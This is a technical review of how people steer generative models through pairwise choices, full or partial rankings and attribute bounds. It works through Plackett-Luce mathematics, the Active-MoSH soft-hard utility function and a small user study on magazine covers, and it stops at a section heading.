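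According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) argue that pairwise answers can be insufficient when groups of people differ systematically, and that developers then need ternary or otherwise richer feedback. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) asks the more basic question of whether an even split reflects different tastes at all. People might also split evenly because the system made them choose between outputs they considered about equal.

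### Noise in the middle

Critics of full ranking say that people know what they like and dislike but order everything in between almost at random. There is some reason to expect this, because if the outputs' utilities follow a bell curve, those in the middle are closer together than those at the ends. With nine outputs and a standard deviation of 1, the best output is on average about 0.55 ahead of the second, while neighbours in the middle are about 0.27 apart. Under the noisy-choice rule, a person would order the top two correctly about 63% of the time and two middle neighbours about 57% of the time.

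Advocates can reply that the Plackett-Luce model already allows for these slips. Under the model, neighbours with similar utilities often change places, so a swap has little effect on the estimates. Most pairs in a long ranking are also not neighbours (28 of the 36 pairs in a ranking of nine), and a middling output still provides useful comparisons with those at the top and bottom.

This reply works less well if the person stops paying attention, because the model assumes that people take as much care over the sixth pick as over the first. Someone who ranks the top three carefully and the rest arbitrarily will appear indifferent among the rest, even if they have clear preferences. A system could allow for more noise in later picks, but it would need enough rankings to estimate how much. It could also ask for only the best few.

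There is little direct evidence on how bad the problem is. The contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, but this figure doesn't separate the middle of a ranking from its ends. The simulations by Zhu and colleagues don't show how bad it is either, because the simulated people followed the Plackett-Luce model exactly. Zhu and colleagues limit their analysis to small sets because, they say, people struggle to compare many items, and they cite a recommendation of no more than seven. Some of InstructGPT's rankings were longer.

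Letting people mark ties is a simple remedy, and Ouyang and colleagues encouraged it when two responses seemed about equally good. They then dropped the ties from training, which removed the noise but also the information that the responses were close. *TODO* (2024) notes that the standard DPO formula cannot use ties. A developer who wants to learn from ties needs a model with a tie option, such as the threshold model that Bıyık and colleagues use for pairs.

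### Where acceptability ends

The person in the example rejects D and E because they fall below the hard bound on realism, but the ranking B, C, A, D, E does not show this. Someone who would use any of the five could give the same ranking, and so could someone who would use none. More rankings don't help, because rankings depend only on differences between utilities.

Ouyang and colleagues faced the same problem when they trained InstructGPT, since their reward model had no natural zero. They set one by shifting the scores so that responses written by the contractors averaged zero. A developer can then see how an output compares with a typical human answer, but not whether a particular user would accept it. The contractors had also rated each response from 1 to 7 and flagged problems such as harmful advice before ranking them. Those ratings provide the absolute judgement that the ranking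 lacks, but they require a second task for every response.

A steering system could get the same information with less work by adding a movable line to the ranking. The person would put B, C and A above the line and D and E below it, or put the line at the top if nothing on the screen was good enough. The system can treat the line as a sixth item with its own utility and avoid showing pictures whose predicted utility is lower. The line adds only one step to the ranking, but it requires the person to keep the same standard from one screen to the next. Advocates of comparison raise the same objection to numerical scores.

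## The case for ranking only the best few

Advocates of partial ranking argue that a person steering a model should order only the outputs near the top, because the person will keep one picture and discard the rest. In the example, the person would rank B, C and A and ignore D and E. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey not yet peer reviewed, describes partial ranking as a common compromise. Ranking takes more effort as the list grows, so people often mark only the best or worst few outputs, or sort them into quality tiers with no order inside a tier.

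Ignoring the poor outputs loses information only if their order would have revealed something new about the person's preferences. Suppose the person's utility is a weighted sum of realism and vividness, and they make no mistakes. Naming B as the best shows that realism has between 1 and 1.67 times the weight of vividness. Ranking C second and A third narrows this to between 1.2 and 1.33. Putting D above E would show only that realism has more than half the weight of vividness, which already follows from the choice of B. With more attributes or a less reliable person, the order of D and E could still help, because the same weights apply to good and bad pictures.

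### The probability of a partial ranking

The Plackett-Luce model handles a partial ranking with one change: the system stops multiplying after the top m picks.

P(best m, in order) = exp(u₁)/[exp(u₁) + … + exp(u_K)] × … × exp(u_m)/[exp(u_m) + … + exp(u_K)]

Each denominator still includes the unranked outputs, because they were on the screen and the person passed over them every time.

In the example, the probability that the person ranks B, C and A as the best three pictures, in that order, is 0.429 × 0.455 × 0.506, or about 10%. This is the combined probability of the two full rankings that start with B, C, A. If the person names only the best picture, only the first factor remains, so the probability of B is 43%.

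The system can use these probabilities to tell the realist from the opposite character, starting from even odds. If the person names B, the probability of the realist rises to 82%. If they rank B, C and A, it rises to about 98%. The full ranking B, C, A, D, E gives a slightly lower 97%, because the opposite character is a little more likely than the realist to put D above E. Averaged over all possible answers, a full ranking is at least as informative as its first three places, but here the last pick adds almost nothing.

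### How much work a shorter ranking saves

A partial ranking settles every pair that includes at least one ranked output:

pairs settled = K(K − 1)/2 − (K − m)(K − m − 1)/2

| Outputs shown | Best one only | Best three | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 pairs | 9 pairs | 10 pairs |
| 9 | 8 pairs | 21 pairs | 36 pairs |
| 20 | 19 pairs | 54 pairs | 190 pairs |

With five pictures, ranking the best three leaves only the order of D and E unsettled and saves one pick out of four. Comparing partial and full ranking on such a small set therefore means comparing two nearly identical tasks. With nine pictures, the person makes three picks instead of eight and still settles more than half of the pairs. With 20, the person makes three picks instead of 19.

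The person still has to look at every picture to find the best three. If looking takes most of the effort, as advocates of full ranking claim, a partial ranking saves less effort than you'd expect from the number of picks.

### Naming one winner from a larger set

The shortest partial ranking is a single click on the best picture. Saha and Gopalan (2018) prove in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* that picking the best of twenty pictures is not much more informative than picking the better of two.

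In their setting, there are n outputs with fixed, unknown utilities. In each round, the system uses the earlier answers to choose K outputs to show, and the answer follows the Plackett-Luce model. The system has to find an output that would beat the true best with a probability above ½ − ε, and it may fail with a probability of at most δ. If the person names only the winner, the number of rounds needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to

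(n/ε²) × ln(1/δ)

The limit doesn't depend on the set size K, so choosing from large sets takes about as many answers as choosing from pairs. If the person ranks the best m, the number of answers needed falls by a factor of about m. Saha and Gopalan also give procedures that come within a logarithmic factor of both limits.

Set size drops out because two effects cancel. A larger set tests more outputs at once, but each output wins less often. If ten pictures are about equally good, a round compares any given two only when one of them wins, which happens about a fifth of the time. One of Saha and Gopalan's procedures keeps a running favourite and tests it against successive groups of rivals. Its guaranteed number of rounds is about 38% lower with sets of five than with pairs, and no set size lowers it by more than half.

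The example shows that a larger set can be worse. Naming the best of all five pictures gives an average of 0.20 bits for telling the realist from the opposite character, while choosing between B and D gives 0.31. With five pictures on the screen, about a quarter of the answers are C, which doesn't help tell the two characters apart because both are equally likely to pick it. A ranking avoids some of this loss because the person also compares the pictures that remain after the first pick.

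These results support ranking a few outputs over naming one, but they give no reason to stop at a few. By the same theory, a full ranking reduces the number of answers by a factor of about K. The factor is approximate because ranking the best four of five already fixes the fifth. The case for stopping early therefore depends on effort, which the theory does not include. If three picks took three times as long as one, the gain would disappear. Advocates have to show that the second and third picks are quicker than the first, which is plausible because the person has already looked at the pictures.

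The number of answers is also far too large for personal steering. With 100 pictures, an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 0.05, the running-favourite procedure needs more than 200,000 answers about sets of five, or about 69,000 if each answer ranks the best three. This is because it treats every picture as unrelated to the others. A steering system that works with attributes can learn about many pictures from one answer, so the theory is more useful for comparing the formats than for estimating how many questions a person will face.

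### Showing fewer pictures instead

A system can also shorten the task by showing fewer pictures and asking for a complete order. In *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014) study how accurately a system can estimate the utility of every item from many such rankings. They use "partial ranking" to mean a full ranking of a subset of the items, and they assume that people follow the Plackett-Luce model and share the same utilities.

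Accuracy depends mainly on the total number of items ranked across all answers. By this count, 40 rankings of five pictures are similar to 100 pairwise choices, since both involve 200 pictures. Longer rankings still have an advantage for the same total. When utilities are nearly equal, the theoretical lower limit on the squared error is more than twice as high for pairs as for rankings of five. Hajek and colleagues also ran simulations with 1,024 items, splitting full rankings into smaller and smaller groups. With plenty of data, the error was roughly four to six times as large by the time they reached pairs.

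Their measure counts errors on poor items as heavily as errors on good ones. Someone looking for one picture has less use for accuracy on the poor items, and may do better to see many candidates and rank only the best.

### Splitting a partial ranking into pairs

A partial ranking is easy to split into pairs incorrectly. The safe rule, which Saha and Gopalan use, is that each ranked output beats every output below it, including those the person left unranked. Under this rule, ranking B, C, A as the best three of five outputs gives nine pairs.

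The estimates would be biased if a developer instead kept only the three pairs among B, C and A, reasoning that the person gave no opinion on D and E. Suppose the person repeatedly names their best two of the five pictures. In a direct choice, they would pick B over E 88% of the time, but among the answers that list both, B comes first only 62% of the time. E is listed only when the person happens to rate it unusually highly, so keeping only the listed pairs discards most of its defeats. The estimated utility of B would be 0.5 higher than E's, when the true difference is 2.0. Collecting more answers would only narrow the uncertainty around the wrong figure. Counting each unranked picture as beaten by every ranked one restores the 88%.

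The safe rule depends on a property of the Plackett-Luce model called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds of picking B over C stay the same whatever else is on the screen. Saha and Gopalan warn that without this property, splitting rankings can produce "arbitrarily inconsistent estimates". For example, suppose the system shows C, B and a near-copy of B. A person who prefers B to C 62% of the time might pick one of the two similar pictures 62% of the time and divide those picks evenly. Each would then win 31% of the rounds and C would win 38%, so C would appear to beat B. Steering systems are likely to run into this problem in later rounds, when the candidates grow more alike.

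Pairs from the same ranking also depend on each other, as Ouyang and colleagues found when they trained InstructGPT. Hajek and colleagues show that this dependence need not do much harm if the system assigns items to people at random. A developer can divide the weight of each pair by one less than the number of items in the ranking. A ranking of nine items then counts 2.25 times as much as a ranking of four, whereas the InstructGPT method gave them equal weight. A developer can instead keep only pairs that share no items, such as two pairs from a ranking of five. Both methods come within a logarithmic factor of the best possible accuracy. Hajek and colleagues proved this for complete rankings of a subset, so their guarantees don't cover applying the same weights to a best-three list.

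### Picking from a grid

In several design tools, the user picks only the best picture in a grid. Koyama, Sato and Goto (2020) describe one in *Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization*, built for tasks that normally involve many sliders. They tried it on photo colours, with 12 settings, and on human body shapes from a learned generative model, with ten.

The system takes a two-dimensional slice through the possible settings and shows samples from it in a grid. The person clicks the best one, and the grid zooms in on that part of the slice. After a few zooms, the system treats the final pick as the slice's best point and chooses a new slice. *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences* (2025), which reuses this kind of grid, explains how the slice is built. The current favourite goes in the centre and the most promising new setting in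 one corner. The second corner is the most promising setting at right angles to the first, and the system fills in the remaining corners by symmetry.

Koyama and colleagues record each pick as a win over the other options, using a version of the noisy-choice rule. In simulations, their method found good settings in fewer rounds than an earlier method in which the person moved a single slider. But each round in the grid takes several clicks, so fewer rounds may not mean less work. A small preliminary study suggested that novices could use the grid to improve photos. Neither the simulations nor the study compared picking the best picture with ranking several.

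The success of these grids is consistent with Saha and Gopalan's result. Neighbouring pictures have similar settings, so a click on one is evidence about a whole region of settings. The system can also use that click to estimate how much the person would like settings they have not seen.

The image-steering system MultiBO also lets people pick several favourites without ordering them. Picking the best three of nine images shows which image the person prefers in 18 pairs, only three fewer than if they also ranked those three. But the missing pairs are the ones among the best three, which matter most to someone who will keep a single picture.

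### Deciding what to rank

Critics object that partial ranking adds a decision that a full ranking doesn't require. Someone ranking the best three must first decide which three belong on the list, and that can be hard. In the earlier example of nine pictures with bell-curve utilities, the third is on average only about 0.30 ahead of the fourth, and the person would put them in the right order about 57% of the time. They would do hardly worse with neighbours in the middle of the ranking, which partial ranking is supposed to spare them from comparing.

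The user study by Chen and colleagues provides some support for the objection. Participants gave partial ranking an average of 3.00 out of 5 for mental effort, compared with 2.25 for full ranking and 2.75 for pairwise choice. However, the study had only 21 participants, and its reported significance tests for effort compare bounds with each of the other formats, so the difference between partial and full ranking could be due to chance.

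Advocates can reply that a better interface removes the extra decision of which three pictures to rank. The person clicks the best picture, it leaves the screen, and they click the best of those that remain. After three clicks, the system has its ranking. The person has followed the same steps as for a full ranking but stopped sooner, so the task should be no harder. The Plackett-Luce model also assumes that choices are made in this order. However, this interface doesn't make the third pick any easier when the third and fourth pictures are close.

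The interface could also let people stop ranking when they no longer care about the order. The truncated formula works for a list of any length, so one person could name a single favourite and another could rank six pictures. If someone stops because all the remaining pictures are bad, that is useful information, but the formula doesn't use it. To use it, the system would have to ask why the person stopped, or treat the end of the list as the line between acceptable and unacceptable pictures.

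## The case for setting targets and limits on attributes

People often know what they need before they see any outputs. Someone choosing a magazine cover may know that the face has to look real and that they would like strong colours. Advocates of bounds argue that a steering system should let this person state both directly rather than infer them from a long series of choices.

The clearest examples come from medicine. In brachytherapy, doctors treat a tumour by placing a radiation source inside or next to it, so a stronger dose to the tumour usually means more radiation for nearby organs. *Modeling Multi-Objective Tradeoffs with Monotonic Utility Functions* (Chen, Dullerud and colleagues, 2024) describes how a clinician planning treatment for cervical cancer might aim to cover more than 95% of the tumour and accept no less than 90%. For the bladder, the aim is a dose below 513 centigrays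 (a unit of absorbed radiation) and the limit is 601. *ALMo* (2026) describes a planning tool that lets clinicians explore possible treatments by moving sliders for such aims and limits. The tool calculates starting points in advance to reduce manual input.

A bound also applies to outputs that nobody has looked at yet. If a system can produce 1,000 pictures spread evenly from 0 to 1 on realism, a hard bound of 0.50 removes about 500 of them at once. Choosing B over D only indirectly affects which other pictures the system shows, by changing its estimate of the person's utility. Bounds also separate acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones, which choices and rankings can't do without an extra button or line.

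### Aspiration and reservation levels

The idea of setting targets and limits is much older than generative models. In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for the way people look for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. Andrzej Wierzbicki, a specialist in decisions with competing objectives, gave this idea a mathematical form in *A mathematical basis for satisficing decision making* (1982).

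In Wierzbicki's reference-point method, the person names the level they hope to reach on each attribute, and these aspiration levels together form the reference point. A program then uses the reference point to find an output on the Pareto frontier. If no output reaches every aspiration level, the program returns one that misses them by as little as possible. If some output exceeds them all, the program keeps improving it until it reaches the frontier, so a person who aims too low gets more than they asked for. The person then looks at the output and revises the levels.

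Later versions of the method add a reservation level for each attribute, the lowest level the person would willingly accept. Soft bounds correspond to aspiration levels and hard bounds to reservation levels, though a hard bound is stricter than a reservation level. A hard bound rejects any output that violates it, whereas reference-point methods typically give an output below the reservation level a poor score.

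People who enter their hopes as limits may rule out every option. None of the five cover pictures has both a realism of at least 0.80 and a vividness of at least 0.60, so a person who set both figures as hard bounds would get nothing back. Gurobi, which sells optimisation software, warns its users about the same mistake and advises them to treat preferences as soft constraints from the start. Setting both a target and a limit lets a person aim high without ruling everything out.

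### The soft-hard utility function

Chen, Dullerud and colleagues combine both kinds of bound in a formula they call the soft-hard function. It converts an output's raw score on one attribute into a utility for that attribute alone. In the simplified version below, z is the raw score, H is the hard bound, S is the soft bound and T is a saturation point above S.

| Raw score | Utility for the attribute |
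|---|---|
| Below H | −∞ |
| At H | 0 |
| Between H and S | (z − H) / (S − H) |
| At S | 1 |
| Between S and T | 1 + β(z − S) / (S − H) |
| At T or above | 1 + β(T − S) / (S − H) |

A score below the hard bound has a utility of minus infinity, so no amount of another attribute can make up for it. Between the hard and soft bounds, utility rises in a straight line from 0 to 1. Above the soft bound, it rises at a fraction β of that rate until the saturation point, where it stops rising so that one attribute can't dominate the others.

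Chen and colleagues use this function in their steering system, Active-MoSH, with β set to 0.25. They set the saturation point 3.9 times as far above the hard bound as the soft bound is. The earlier paper used 2.0, but they found the higher value more reliable when people kept changing their bounds.

Suppose the person choosing a cover sets hard bounds of 0.50 on realism and 0.30 on vividness, with soft bounds of 0.80 and 0.60. These are stricter overall than the bounds in the earlier example.

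| Image | Realism | Vividness | Utility for realism | Utility for vividness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.08 | −∞ |
| B | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.80 | −∞ | 1.17 |
| E | 0.20 | 0.90 | −∞ | 1.25 |

The hard bounds exclude A, D and E. For realism, the soft bound is 0.30 above the hard bound and B is 0.25 above it, so B scores 0.25/0.30, or 0.83. If a multiplication sign appears at this step in the Active-MoSH paper, it should be a division sign, which is how Chen, Dullerud and colleagues write it. Multiplying would give B only 0.075 for realism, and the utility would jump from 0.09 to 1 at the soft bound.

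The closer together the bounds are, the more each improvement between them is worth. With bounds of 0.50 and 0.80, an extra 0.10 of realism between them adds 0.33 to the utility. If the person lowered the soft bound to 0.60, the same improvement would add 1, and C would score 1 for realism instead of 0.33. Lowering a target therefore also gives more weight to small gains near the limit, whether or not the person intends it.

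### Choosing between acceptable outputs

Bounds reduce the five pictures to B and C but don't settle which is better. The utilities for realism and vividness add up to 1.33 for both pictures, so a plain average would call them equal. Chen and colleagues instead use a rule from Wierzbicki's work, the augmented Chebyshev function, which depends mainly on an output's worst shortfall:

score = −(largest weighted shortfall) − γ × (sum of shortfalls)

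A shortfall is the distance between an output's utility for an attribute and an ideal value. Each attribute's weight represents its importance to the person, and the constant γ controls how much the total shortfall counts. If the ideal is a utility of 1 on each attribute, B falls short by 0.17 on realism and 0.50 on vividness, while C falls short by 0.67 on realism and meets the ideal on vividness. With weights of one half each, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.25 for B and 0.33 for C, so B wins. It wins whenever realism has more than about 43% of the weight.

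This rule favours outputs that do reasonably well on everything over outputs that do very well on one attribute and badly on another. If the Pareto frontier bends inward, as it does in the brachytherapy problem that Chen and colleagues used in their simulations, the rule can also find points that no weighted average would select. But the system still has to learn the weights, even if the person sets every bound perfectly.

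### A moved slider as a noisy observation

Each time the person moves a bound, Active-MoSH updates its estimates of the true bounds and of the weights, and uses both to choose the next outputs. When the person is satisfied, they can pick any output they have seen.

The system doesn't take the slider's position literally, because people can't place a limit exactly. It treats the position as a noisy measurement of a true bound and represents its own uncertainty with a bell curve. Suppose it starts with an estimate of 0.5 for the minimum realism, with a variance of 0.04, and the person moves the slider to 0.7. If the variance of slider positions around the true bound is 0.01, the new estimate is an average in which each figure counts in proportion to its precision, or one divided by its variance:

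new estimate = (0.5/0.04 + 0.7/0.01) / (1/0.04 + 1/0.01) = 82.5/125 = 0.66

The person's setting counts four times as much as the starting estimate because it is four times as precise. The variance falls to 0.008. The system may therefore still show a picture with a realism of 0.68, even though this appears to be outside the range set on the slider. If the person sees such a picture and doesn't change any of the bounds, the system becomes more certain of its estimates.

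This method works well when someone has a fixed limit in mind but places the slider imprecisely, and less well when they change their mind, because the formula weights old and new settings equally. If the person set the minimum to 0.3 in three rounds and then raised it to 0.7, the estimate would be only 0.41. Chen and colleagues describe clinicians who revise their bounds as they find out what is achievable, so their motivating example doesn't quite match the assumption of a fixed true bound. Giving recent settings more weight would help.

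### A moved slider as a ranking

The system also needs to learn how much each attribute matters, and here Chen and colleagues make a more questionable assumption. When the person moves a bound, they treat it as if the person had ranked every output on the screen by how close it is to the new position. They then apply the Plackett-Luce model to this ranking and shift the estimated weights towards those that make the ranking more probable.

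The argument is that people judge options relative to a reference point, so moving a target or limit changes which trade-offs they care about. This is plausible for a soft bound, since someone who moves the target for realism to 0.75 probably wants pictures near 0.75. It's less plausible for a hard bound, because a minimum rules out low values without implying any preference for values just above it. A tenant who refuses flats smaller than 40 square metres may still prefer one of 80 to one of 41.

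Suppose A, B and C are on the screen and the soft bounds are still 0.80 and 0.60. The hard bound on vividness is 0.10, so A is acceptable. The person raises the minimum realism from 0.50 to 0.55. They want as much realism as possible and would rank the pictures A, B, C.

| Image | Realism | Distance from the new minimum | Rank the system infers | Rank the person would give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
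| C | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.20 | 2 | 2 |
| A | 0.90 | 0.35 | 3 | 1 |

The person asked for more realism, but the inferred ranking is exactly backwards. If the system had considered it equally likely that realism had 80% or 20% of the weight, the ranking C, B, A would reduce the probability of the 80% weight from 50% to about 33%. The system would then conclude that the person probably cares more about vividness.

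The rule can also rank a picture highly just after the person has rejected it. In the earlier example, the person disliked D and raised the minimum realism from 0.30 to 0.50 to exclude it. D has a realism of 0.40 and C has 0.60, so both are 0.10 from the new bound and tie for first place, ahead of B. Chen and colleagues anticipate this when they explain the method, saying that pictures that meet a raised minimum take priority over those that don't. But according to their implementation notes, the system ranks by distance alone.

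Active-MoSH did worse on average in simulations when the ranking step was removed, which is some evidence that the step is useful. But the simulated users adjusted bounds to close in on an ideal point, so distance from a bound was a better guide to their preferences than it would be for the person above. That person could correct the mistake by raising the soft bound on realism to 0.90, which would put A first. A more cautious system would infer from a raised minimum only that the person prefers outputs above it to outputs below it, and would wait for other evidence before ranking the outputs above it.

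### Choosing a small set to show

To choose the next outputs, Active-MoSH first builds a large pool of candidates. It randomly draws a set of weights and bounds from its current estimates of the person's preferences, then looks for the output that would be best under them. It scores settings with uncertain results optimistically, so that it doesn't keep returning to familiar ones. Repeating this with new draws fills the pool with candidates that suit different preferences the person might have.

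The system then selects a few candidates so that, whatever the true weights are, at least one is nearly as good as the best in the pool. The earlier examples of the realist and the opposite character, who prefers vivid pictures, show why this is harder than it sounds.

| Pictures shown | Utility ratio for the realist | Utility ratio for the opposite character | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
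| B | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| D | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| C and B | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| C and D | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| B and D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A simple method that adds one picture at a time would start with C, the safest single picture. Whichever picture it added next, one character would still have a ratio of 0.75. The best pair, B and D, does not include C. Active-MoSH avoids this problem by using an existing algorithm that is guaranteed to match the worst-case result of the best small set, though it may need to show somewhat more outputs.

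In tests outside medicine, Chen, Dullerud and colleagues found that five outputs captured over 99% of the utility in the larger pool. The tests used the soft-hard function both to select outputs and to measure success, so the result shows that the method summarises the pool well. Whether a real person would find what they want among the five depends on how well the function describes that person's preferences.

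### Looking just outside the limits

Someone who sets limits early may exclude an output they would have liked. To check for this, Chen and colleagues added a second component, C-MoSH, to Active-MoSH. It loosens one hard bound slightly, keeps the others in place, and looks for outputs that beat the person's current best on some attribute. Because generating outputs can take a lot of resources, it uses its predictions to identify those most likely to improve on the current best. It runs the search ten times and discards any results that break the remaining bounds or fail to beat the current best.

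If B is the person's current best and the minimum vividness is 0.30, lowering that minimum to 0.20 admits A. The system would show A because its realism is 0.90, compared with 0.75 for B. The person can then decide whether 0.15 more realism is worth accepting a picture less vivid than their original minimum. The person in the example ranks A below B and would refuse, but would now know how much realism they were giving up by keeping the limit.

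This check addresses the main worry about hard bounds, but a limit that the system regularly tests is closer to a strong preference than to a rule. That seems right for a magazine cover. For a dose limit that protects an organ, the person needs a way to mark the bound as one the system must not test, or it may offer a tempting option that they should not take. The check also covers only options just outside the bounds, so it won't help someone whose limits are far from what they would enjoy.

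### Attribute targets in language models

Developers have also applied targets and limits to text. SteerLM, a 2023 method from Nvidia researchers, trains a language model on responses labelled with scores for attributes such as helpfulness, humour and toxicity. A user can then request a level of each attribute. These levels work like soft bounds without any hard bounds, because the model is trained to match them but may miss.

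*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) adds limits by maximising one main quality, such as helpfulness, while requiring secondary qualities, such as harmlessness, to reach set thresholds. The thresholds apply while the model generates text, so a developer can change them without retraining it. This follows Simon's idea of satisficing, since the secondary qualities only have to be good enough.

Chen, Dullerud and colleagues tested soft and hard bounds together on a language model that had to be both concise and informative. They used proxy tuning, which changes a large model's behaviour with the help of smaller ones. For each attribute, they took one small model trained to produce that attribute and one without the training. Whenever the large model chose its next word, they adjusted its score for each possible word as follows:

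adjusted score = large model's score + θ₁(trained₁ − untrained₁) + θ₂(trained₂ − untrained₂)

The weights θ₁ and θ₂ control how strongly the response leans towards conciseness and informativeness. The search varied each weight between 0 and 1.5 and looked for combinations that met a hard bound of 0.5 and a soft bound of 0.6 on both attributes. Conciseness was a rescaled character count, and GPT-4 scored informativeness from 0 to 100. The researchers averaged the results over five prompts. They set the bounds themselves, so the experiment tested the search method but didn't measure whether users would find such bounds helpful.

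In one example of what can go wrong, the prompt asked for three tips for staying healthy. With no weight on informativeness, the model gave three short tips, and GPT-4 scored the response 50. With a weight of 0.58, the score rose to 70, but the response contained seven tips and a stray remark about power naps. This would look like progress to someone tracking only informativeness. The instruction to give three tips had no slider, so the system did not enforce it.

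*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) measured such side effects more systematically. The researchers asked language models to rewrite texts so that certain attributes, such as reading difficulty, changed by a requested amount. The models also changed attributes they should have left alone. Better prompts, picking the best of several attempts, and further training helped to varying degrees, but the side effects remained a problem.

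Bounds can prevent some side effects of adjusting an attribute, because a person can first set limits on the other attributes they want to protect. This works only for side effects that the person foresees and the system can measure. Choosing between finished outputs does not require foresight, because the person can see an unwanted change, such as extra tips, and reject the response.

### Attributes that people can name and systems can measure

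The strongest objection to bounds is that they need an attribute that the person can name, the system can score, and the generative model can change without disturbing much else. Radiation doses meet these conditions well, so the treatment-planning case is among the best evidence for bounds. A clinician knows what a bladder dose is, software can calculate it, and Chen, Dullerud and colleagues cite professional guidelines that give target values.

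Targets and limits are harder to set for pictures. A person may want a portrait that looks "thoughtful" or may have no word for what is missing. Vafa and colleagues found that people often can't describe a picture well enough to reproduce it. A slider requires a number as well as a description. Participants in Chen and colleagues' user study rated bounds as more mentally demanding than any other format.

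People don't have to supply the number for a bound themselves. An interface could let them point to the least realistic picture they would still accept, then use that picture's realism score as the bound. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (Ozaki et al., 2023) offers another option, combining pairwise choices with "improvement requests". Someone looking at C could ask for more realism without saying how much. Such a request gives less information than a bound but requires much less precision. Both methods still need the attribute to have a name, or at least a score.

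An attribute can be hard to measure even when it is easy to name. To prepare the pictures for their user study, Chen and colleagues trained one small language model to make image prompts more realistic and another to make them more vivid. They combined the two at 31 strengths each, which gave 961 combinations per subject, and fed the resulting prompts to an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then scored each picture for realism and vividness. Training took up to about 12 hours per attribute on three powerful graphics processors. A company can train once for many users, but someone who cares about an unusual attribute can't expect to find a slider for it.

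GPT-4o-mini also wrote the example prompts used in training and selected which of the most similar ones produced the better picture. Any flaw in how it scores realism could therefore have affected both the pictures and the scale on which participants set their bounds. Someone who judges realism differently from how the model scores it may set a sensible bound and still get the wrong pictures.

Hard bounds make scoring errors more harmful. Suppose the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.10. A picture whose true realism is 0.60 would then score below a hard bound of 0.50 about 16% of the time, and the system would reject it before the person could see it and correct the mistake. In a ranking, the person would still see the picture and could judge it for themselves. C-MoSH reduces this risk by showing some outputs from just outside the limits. A system could also reject an output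 only when it is confident that the true score is below the bound, but it would then show more pictures that the person doesn't want.

The soft-hard function also assumes that more of an attribute is never worse. This holds for tumour coverage but not for vividness, since many people want colour that isn't garish. A person who likes a vividness between 0.40 and 0.60 could set a minimum of 0.40, but the function would still score 0.90 higher than 0.60. The designer can fix this by adding a second attribute, mutedness, that rises as vividness falls, and letting the person set bounds on both. But each attribute adds two bounds, and Active-MoSH allows only one change per round. With the six objectives in the treatment-planning case, adjusting every bound once would take 12 rounds. A single choice between two plans reflects all six objectives, although it reveals less about each.

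Advocates can accept that bounds don't express everything a person wants. Active-MoSH lets the person finish by picking any output they have seen, so they can consider qualities that have no slider, such as the expression on a face. A system could go further by using bounds to remove outputs the person knows they don't want, then choices or short rankings to decide among the rest. This would suit someone who has a firm minimum for realism but can't describe what else they want.

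## Which format gets people to the output they want

The most direct test of the four formats is a user study by Chen and colleagues, in which people chose magazine covers with each format in turn. Bounds did best on most measures, but the study was small and several features of its design favored bounds.

### The magazine covers

The researchers recruited 21 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks. Each worker played a cover designer for an educational magazine and looked for a portrait of Albert Einstein or Barack Obama that suited a written brief. Each brief corresponded to target scores for realism and colour vividness, both on a scale from 0 to 100. The brief for scholarly journals called for documentary accuracy and muted colour (realism about 90, vividness about 5). The one for school magazines called for striking colours and allowed less accuracy (about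 15 and 85). The one for popular magazines called for a balance, with targets of about 55 and 60 for Obama.

The pictures came from the pool described earlier. The researchers had made them with Stable Diffusion XL, using proxy tuning, a method from *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024), to vary the prompts. Participants saw realism and vividness scores from GPT-4o-mini under the pictures.

Each participant worked through four briefs, one per format, in random order. In every round they looked at a few pictures, gave feedback and received a new set. They could stop whenever they liked and pick any picture they had seen. The formats worked as follows:

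- For pairwise choice, they clicked the better of two pictures, and the instructions told them to choose even if they liked neither.
- For full ranking, they typed the numbers of all the pictures in order, separated by commas.
- For partial ranking, they typed the numbers of the best three.
- For bounds, they moved two handles on a slider for each attribute. The left handle set the hard bound and the right handle the soft bound.

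Participants could do the whole exercise twice. The researchers used only the second attempt for the main outcome measures, so that the novelty of the formats would have worn off. They don't say how many people came back, but the printed ratings suggest about 12. Whole-number ratings from 21 people can't average 3.75 or 2.25, while ratings from 12 people can produce every average in the paper except one.

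### Results after two rounds

Chen and colleagues measured how fast each format worked by its utility ratio at the second round. Bounds did better than pairwise choice and full ranking, with an adjusted p-value of 0.05 for each comparison. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the formats were equal, and "adjusted" means corrected for multiple comparisons. For bounds against partial ranking, the adjusted p-value was 0.07, above their threshold of 0.05.

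These tests were one-sided, so they could only detect an advantage for bounds. Two-sided tests, which can also detect a disadvantage, would double the p-values to about 0.10, 0.10 and 0.14, and none would meet the threshold. But the researchers used Welch's t-test, which treats the results for different formats as coming from different people. The same people used every format, so a test that compared each person's results across formats would probably have been more sensitive. With a dozen people, either kind of test can reliably detect only large differences.

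Comparing formats by number of rounds puts pairwise choice at a disadvantage. After two rounds, the person has seen at most four pictures, and the system has had only one click to guide its choice of the second pair. Someone who ranks sets of five could have seen ten. If the pictures came at random from the pool, four would include at least one from the best tenth about 34% of the time, and ten would about 65% of the time. A round of pairwise choice is also much quicker, so a person could have made three choices in the time it took to move one bound.

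The second round is also too early to show what people end up with. Participants rated their satisfaction with their final picture from 0 to 100, which is close to what someone choosing a format would want to know. The published results don't include those ratings or the utility of the final pictures.

### Times and ratings

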